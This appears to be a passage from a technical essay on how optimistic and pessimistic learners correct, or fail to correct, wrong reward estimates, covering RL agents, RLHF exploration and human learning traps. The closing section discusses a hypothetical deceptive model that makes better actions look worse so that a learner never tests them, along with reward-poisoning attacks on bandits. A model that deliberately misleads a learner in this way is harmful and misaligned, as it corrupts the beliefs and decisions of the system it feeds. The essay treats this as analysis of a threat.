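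In the second setup, the agent learned about each tile separately and did not know the layout or the number of dispensers. The Bayes-mixture agent earned significantly more with this broader set of models than with the narrower one. After finding a dispenser, it sometimes kept exploring because it still thought there might be better ones, whereas with the narrower set it became certain at once and stayed. With either set, it had more or less stopped exploring by about step 150. In one maze of 20 by 20 tiles, it settled at a poor dispenser in the lower part and never found the profitable one near the top. It kept its low expectations of the unvisited tiles because nothing that happened at the poor dispenser could contradict them.

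Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayes-mixture agent, although it has the better theoretical guarantee. It searches slowly because it draws one location, walks there and waits for six steps. The six-step planning limit also hurt its performance, as it did in the later comparison with Inq. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per decision and a ten-step horizon, the gap narrowed, because simulating one model takes less time than simulating the whole mixture.

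Other agents in the study ignored rewards and sought information. One found the dispenser by step 36, moved on, and had explored more than 90% of the maze by step 440. Such an agent would reveal reward predictions that are too low as readily as those that are too high, but it has no reason to collect the reward it finds. Two others preferred observations they thought improbable. In the simpler setup they stayed at the dispenser because its random payouts were the only thing they still could not predict.

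Aslanides and colleagues describe Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent but do not run it. Their planner uses an upper confidence bound to choose which simulated futures to examine, which makes the search for a plan optimistic but does not make the agent act on the most favourable model. *AIXIjs* (2017), the thesis that documents the software, also includes trap tiles. A trap looks like an empty tile until the agent steps on it, and from then on the agent receives the wall penalty at every step. Running an optimistic agent in such a maze would show how often optimism leads into traps. Cohen and colleagues later ran their agent Inq in similar mazes, but they did not compare it with an optimistic agent of this kind either.

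### High estimates and the price of caution

Practical systems learn the values of actions directly. In Q-learning, the agent moves its estimate for an action towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It has to estimate that next value itself, which biases its estimates upwards, because if several actions are equally good and their estimates contain random errors, the highest estimate is probably too high.

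Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, calculate the size of this bias and propose a way to control it. Their agent keeps $N$ estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest of the $N$ for each action, and then chooses the action for which this lowest figure is highest. The rule has the same form as the pessimistic agent's. Suppose $M$ actions are equally good and the errors are independent and spread evenly between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The expected bias is then

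$$\gamma\tau\,(1-2t),\qquad t=\prod_{k=1}^{M}\frac{k}{k+1/N}.$$

With eight actions, the formula gives:

| Number of estimates $N$ | Expected bias, as a multiple of $\gamma\tau$ |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | +0.78 |
| 2 | +0.40 |
| 3 | +0.13 |
| 4 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −0.44 |

Lan and colleagues then tested whether high or low estimates do more harm. An agent chooses between Right, which ends the episode with no reward, and Left, which leads to eight actions with very noisy rewards. In one version these rewards average slightly above zero, so Left is better, and in the other they average slightly below zero. (The paper gives the averages as 0.1 and −0.1 in the results caption but as 1 and −1 in the text.) The results are averages over 5,000 runs.

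When Left was better, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest, because its inflated estimates led it to go left. Double Q-learning, an older method that tends to underestimate, settled on a worse policy, even though every agent chose at random one time in ten and so went left in at least 5% of episodes. These occasional trials did not correct its estimates, because the learning rule kept them low. When Right was better, all the methods found the best policy, and Double Q-learning was the fastest. Overestimation therefore only slowed learning, whereas underestimation kept Double Q-learning from finding the best policy within the length of the experiment.

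High estimates can do lasting damage in harder problems. Lan and colleagues added noise to the reward in a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. With very strong noise, ordinary Q-learning did not reach the goal within 5,000 steps. The researchers' method matched or beat the alternatives on seven small video games. In two of these games, agents with many estimates learned more slowly than agents with few, but ended up with higher scores.

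By then, cautious estimates were already common in robot control. The leading methods were actor-critic algorithms, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), one of the best at the time, trained two critics and used the lower of their estimates. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, call the resulting problem pessimistic underexploration. If the lower estimate has a false peak at some action, the actor moves there and narrows its choices around it, so it no longer tries the more distant actions that would reveal the error. They report evidence of this in a simulated four-legged robot.

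Their algorithm explores using a high estimate of an action's value and learns using a low one. The high estimate is the average of the two critics' estimates plus a multiple of half the difference between them. Suppose the critics' estimates are 8 and 12 for one action, and 9 and 9 for another. The low estimates are then 8 and 9, so the second action ranks higher. With a multiplier of 1, the high estimates are 12 and 9, so the agent explores in the direction of the first. The algorithm also limits how far exploration can depart from the learned policy, partly to avoid disastrous actions.

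On a simulated humanoid, the hardest of five tasks, the optimistic algorithm's final score was 5,033 ± 147, about 10% higher than SAC's 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals). The optimistic algorithm was somewhat better on the four-legged robot and about equal on a walking task, and on another task the results varied too much to tell which was better. To check whether optimism was responsible, Ciosek and colleagues ran a version that explored with the low estimate instead. It did worse on the humanoid but little or no worse on the other tasks.

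This is direct evidence that understatements can survive in a trained system and that testing high estimates helps to remove them. But the method depends on the two critics disagreeing. If both give the best action the same low value, the difference between them is zero, so the upper estimate is just as low. That can easily happen, since both critics learn from the same target values. The agent then has the same problem as an optimistic agent whose models all understate the same action.

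A follow-up, *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024), sets the degree of optimism separately for the actor and the critic, so a designer can guard against inflated estimates in the critic and too little exploration by the actor.

### When acting does not correct an estimate

An optimistic agent refutes an overstatement by comparing its prediction with the reward it receives, but Q-learning often compares one prediction with another. Suppose state S leads to state T with no reward, and the agent values T at 5 when its true value is 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent's target for S is 4.5 instead of 0.9. However many times the agent visits S, the target will stay at 4.5 until the estimate for T changes.

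In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) studied how much this matters. They use the term "corrective feedback" for the process in which an agent picks an action because its estimate is too high, sees the true reward, and lowers the estimate. This works in a bandit problem. In longer problems, the agent eventually reaches T and could correct its value there, but it often visits late states least. In their example of a tree with seven states, every episode passes through the first state, while an agent that moves at random reaches each of the four end states only once in four episodes on average. A neural network adds to the problem because an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others, and frequent updates based on wrong targets can spoil values that were already right.

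To separate this problem from a lack of exploration, Kumar and colleagues gave the learner every possible transition in a set of small problems and varied only how often it trained on each. They checked whether errors fell in the states that the current policy visited most. When the learner trained on true values, these errors fell until it had nearly finished learning, after about 25 rounds. When it trained on its own estimates, they rose for long periods. In some runs the learner settled permanently on wrong values, even though the network could have represented the right ones.

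They also proved that the delay can be exponential. In some problems with $2^H$ states, Q-learning needs on the order of $\gamma^{-H}$ updates, if it converges at all. At $\gamma=0.9$, every ten additional levels multiply that number by about 2.9.

DisCor's remedy is to train less on doubtful targets. A second network estimates how much error has built up in each value, and the learner gives each piece of data a weight that shrinks exponentially with the estimated error of its target. On a benchmark of ten robot tasks learned together, SAC with this weighting had a success rate 50% higher than SAC without it. After 500,000 steps, the weighted version had made progress on seven tasks and the unweighted version on three. The gains on easier standard tasks were small.

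Kumar and colleagues measured the absolute size of the errors, so their experiments do not separate overestimates from underestimates. But the argument applies most clearly to overestimates, which one would expect acting to correct. It also shows how much the proofs about optimistic agents depend on how those agents test their models. Sunehag and Hutter's agent keeps acting on a prediction of future reward until the reward arrives or fails to arrive. A learner that updates after every step can keep visiting a state because it expects a later reward, and can count that expectation as evidence.

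### Learning from a fixed record

Sometimes a learner cannot act until it has finished learning. For example, a hospital may want to learn a treatment policy from old patient records without trying new treatments. The learner searches for the policy with the highest estimated value, and nothing corrects the estimate if it is wrong.

In the three-action example, actions a, b and c give rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. Suppose the record contains only a and b. It refutes the understating model, which predicted 0 for b, but not the overstating model, which predicts 1.0 for c. An optimistic learner therefore recommends c. If the learner could act, it would try c once, receive 0.6 and switch to b, losing 0.3 in total. If someone instead follows its recommendation and never revises it, the loss is 0.3 at every step. A pessimistic learner recommends b because the certain 0.9 for b is better than the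 worst case of 0.6 for c.

Without feedback, pessimism therefore has an advantage that it lacks when the agent can act. But a pessimistic learner still cannot discover anything the record leaves out. If the record contains only a, the learner recommends c, because the worst case for b is 0 under the understating model.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the history of this problem. When researchers began to train agents inside learned models of the world, the agents found policies that did well in the model but badly in reality, especially in situations with little data. An agent that acts in the real world can correct such errors by trial and error, but one that trains only inside the model cannot. Methods for learning from fixed data have therefore tended to be conservative. For example, MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues, 2020) changes the model so that any highly uncertain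 step leads to a state the agent can never leave. This artificial state resembles the hell of a dogmatic prior, but its purpose is to keep the agent where the data are reliable.

The main result of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is that errors of this kind are almost unavoidable. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. Write $J$ for a policy's true value and $\hat J$ for its value under the model. The model is exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

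$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi).$$

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to policies that may choose actions at random. If the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, every model is exploitable except those that give all policies the same value or rank them all correctly. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the true value and lowers the model's value, the policies before and after it form an exploitable pair. If no policy has such a change, the model must either give all policies the same value or rank them all correctly. The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that are close to optimal.

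These reversals can be tiny, so the paper also asks when they stay below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state. A reversal in which both gaps exceed $\varepsilon$ is impossible if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

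With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it roughly tenfold, to 101 steps, requires a model that is a hundred times more accurate, with $\delta=0.0001$.

The theorem says nothing about whether an agent could discover a reversal by acting, but we can work this out from the definition. Adding the two gaps gives

$$\big[\hat J(\pi')-J(\pi')\big]+\big[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big]>0.$$

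The first bracket is the amount by which the model overstates the reward of the policy it ranks higher, and the second is the amount by which it understates the reward of the better one. At least one of them must be positive. If the first is, an agent that follows $\pi'$ receives less than predicted and can correct the model. If only the second is, the agent receives at least what the model predicted and has no reason to try the better policy. Shah's model produces its reversals in this second way.

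*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is a mathematical paper with a three-state example and no experiments with trained agents. It assumes the reward function is known and studies wrong predictions of the next state. It matters here because an agent confined to a learned model is exposed to both kinds of error, and greater accuracy makes these errors smaller but does not remove them.

### Optimism in preference training

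Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements in a similar way. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and further training steers the language model towards responses with high predicted rewards. People can check the new responses that the reward model rates highly only if developers keep collecting comparisons during training, instead of using a fixed set.

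According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), many studies had already found benefits from fresh comparisons, but their methods explored only passively, by sampling responses from the current language model and relying on its randomness to produce something new. If the reward model undervalues a good response, the language model produces it less often as training continues, so people get fewer chances to say they like it.

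In 2024 several groups added optimism. Their methods differ in detail, but the 2025 paper sums up their common idea in one formula. After each round $t$, the system chooses the reward function

$$r_{t+1}=\arg\max_{r}\Big\{-\ell(r,\mathcal D_t)+\alpha\max_\pi J(r,\pi)\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell(r,\mathcal D_t)$ measures how badly $r$ fits the comparisons collected so far, and the second term is the value of the best policy if $r$ were true. With $\alpha=0$ the system chooses the reward function that fits best. If $\alpha$ is positive and several reward functions fit about equally well, it prefers the one whose best policy has the highest value. This is a gradual version of the optimistic agent's rule that penalizes poor fit instead of limiting the choice to a plausible set.

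Suppose the best response so far has a reward of 0.6, and nobody has judged another response, z. One reward function assigns z a reward of 0.2 and has a misfit of 10.0. Another assigns it 0.9 and has a misfit of 10.3. The neutral system picks the first function because it fits better, and so does not produce z. With $\alpha=2$, the first scores $-10.0+1.2=-8.8$ and the second $-10.3+1.8=-8.5$, so the optimistic system picks the second and produces z. If someone then judges z worse than the old response, the usual statistical model of comparisons adds 0.51 to the first function's misfit and 0.85 to the second's, and the first now scores higher. A judgement in favour of z would have widened the second's lead.

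For fixed data, Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, use the same bonus with its sign reversed. The system then favours the reward function that predicts less reward, which in the example is the first one by a wide margin. They prove guarantees for both versions that match the known rates for ordinary reinforcement learning. Optimism suits a system that will receive new judgements, because these can correct its errors, while pessimism suits one that will not.

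*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) adds optimism to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper describes its algorithm as the first practical exploration method for RLHF that provably needs few samples and works with a broad range of models. The proof does not cover tasks in which the outcome of a response is partly random.

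Work published in 2025 found problems with this first generation of methods. The title of *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* refers to the need for a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the largest reward. This growth may come from the model of comparisons, in which a response that is better than another by 10 units loses only about one comparison in 22,000. Distinguishing a lead of 10 from a lead of 11 or 12 therefore takes at least that many comparisons.

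*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) makes a more basic objection, which is that the earlier bonuses can fail to produce optimism at all. RLHF normally penalises the language model for departing from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. With this penalty, of strength $\beta$, the value of the best policy is

$$\max_\pi J(r,\pi)=\beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

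where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the reference model. A response that the reference model hardly ever produces barely affects the sum. Suppose z has a reference probability of 0.001, the old response has the rest, and $\beta=0.1$. Raising the reward of z from 0.2 to 0.9 then raises the bonus by only 0.002, where it was 0.3 without the penalty. The optimistic system in the example would choose the first reward function after all and would have no more reason to produce z than the neutral one.

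The 2025 paper therefore counts a bonus as optimistic only if it pushes the system towards responses the system is uncertain about. The bonus must do this without anyone measuring the uncertainty directly, which would take too much computation for a large language model. In preference training, people judge overrated responses as long as new comparisons are collected, but whether they ever judge underrated ones depends on the details of the bonus.

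### People who avoid what they expect to be bad

Jerker Denrell and James March described the same asymmetry in human learning in 2001. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat down on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. For example, a learner might choose between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives either 1 or 0. The learner keeps taking the risky option until its average reward falls below 0.5, then switches to the safe one for good. If the risky option gives 1 with probability 0.4, the learner is certain to give it up, after five tries on average. If the probability is 0.6, the risky option is better, but the learner still gives it up with probability two thirds.

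Fazio, Eiser and Shook tested this with a computer game in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004). Players see beans and decide which to eat. The beans range from circular to oblong and have one to ten speckles, and each kind is either good or bad for the player (Fazio, *BeanFest*). Players who avoid a bean do not find out whether it was good or bad.

The players learned to recognise the bad beans better than the good ones. One-sided feedback is enough to produce this difference. A player might at first misjudge 30 of 100 good beans and 30 of 100 bad ones. The player eats the 70 good beans and 30 bad beans that look good, and learns the value of each. The player is then right about every bad bean but still wrong about the 30 good ones left uneaten.

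The experiments tested both errors in one design and checked the explanation for the difference in learning. The difference disappeared when players found out about each bean whether or not they ate it, so people did not simply remember bad experiences better. Fazio and colleagues also found that players generalised more strongly from bad beans than from good ones, and judged unfamiliar beans to be bad more often than good. The stronger generalisation increases the harm from each bad bean, since players also avoid others that resemble it.

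In their work on learning traps, Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis (2018) show how generalisation can make a false belief persist. Suppose that only mushrooms that are both red and spotted are poisonous. Someone who gets ill once and then avoids all red mushrooms will never be poisoned again. Every mushroom this person eats fits the rule, even though half of the red ones might have been safe. Eating many other mushrooms does not expose the error, because the rule is wrong only about red mushrooms without spots, which this person never eats.

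Low expectations do not always reduce people's rewards. In a 2018 study of a bandit task, Dalin Guo and Angela Yu found that people expected too little from the arms they had not chosen. Their simulations suggest that such pessimism can increase total reward if a person wrongly believes that the payouts keep changing and also chooses partly at random. Such a person explores a great deal, and low expectations reduce that exploration. Suppose someone knows that one of four arms pays 0.7, and chooses each arm with probability proportional to $e^{5x}$, where $x$ is its expected payout. If the person expects 0.5 from each of the other arms, they choose the known arm 48% of the time. If they expect 0.3, they choose it 71% of the time, and so earn more when the known arm is in fact the best.

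### Errors that nobody chose

None of these experiments was designed around a source that misreports rewards to steer the learner. In the maze of Aslanides and colleagues, the false models simply put the dispenser in the wrong place. The wrong values in the studies by Lan, Ciosek and Kumar come from noise, limited data and the way the networks learn. The preference-training methods treat errors in the reward model as the result of too few comparisons. In the players' game, a bean's value doesn't depend on what the players believe about it.

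Accidental errors are less dangerous than chosen ones of the same size. Suppose ten actions are better than the one an agent currently takes, and each has an independent one-half chance of looking worse. All ten look worse only about once in 1,000 cases. Otherwise, an optimistic agent still has a better action to try. Shah's model would make all ten look worse every time while predicting the target's reward exactly. In the maze, a comparable model would describe two dispensers correctly, except that it would predict no reward at the better one. Aslanides and colleagues' simpler set of models could not contain such a model, since each model in that set has only one dispenser.

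Jun and colleagues studied an attacker on bandit learners, which comes closest to a deliberate deceiver. But this attacker changes the rewards the learner observes, so even trying the better arm gives a false result. A deceptive model can change only what the agent expects.
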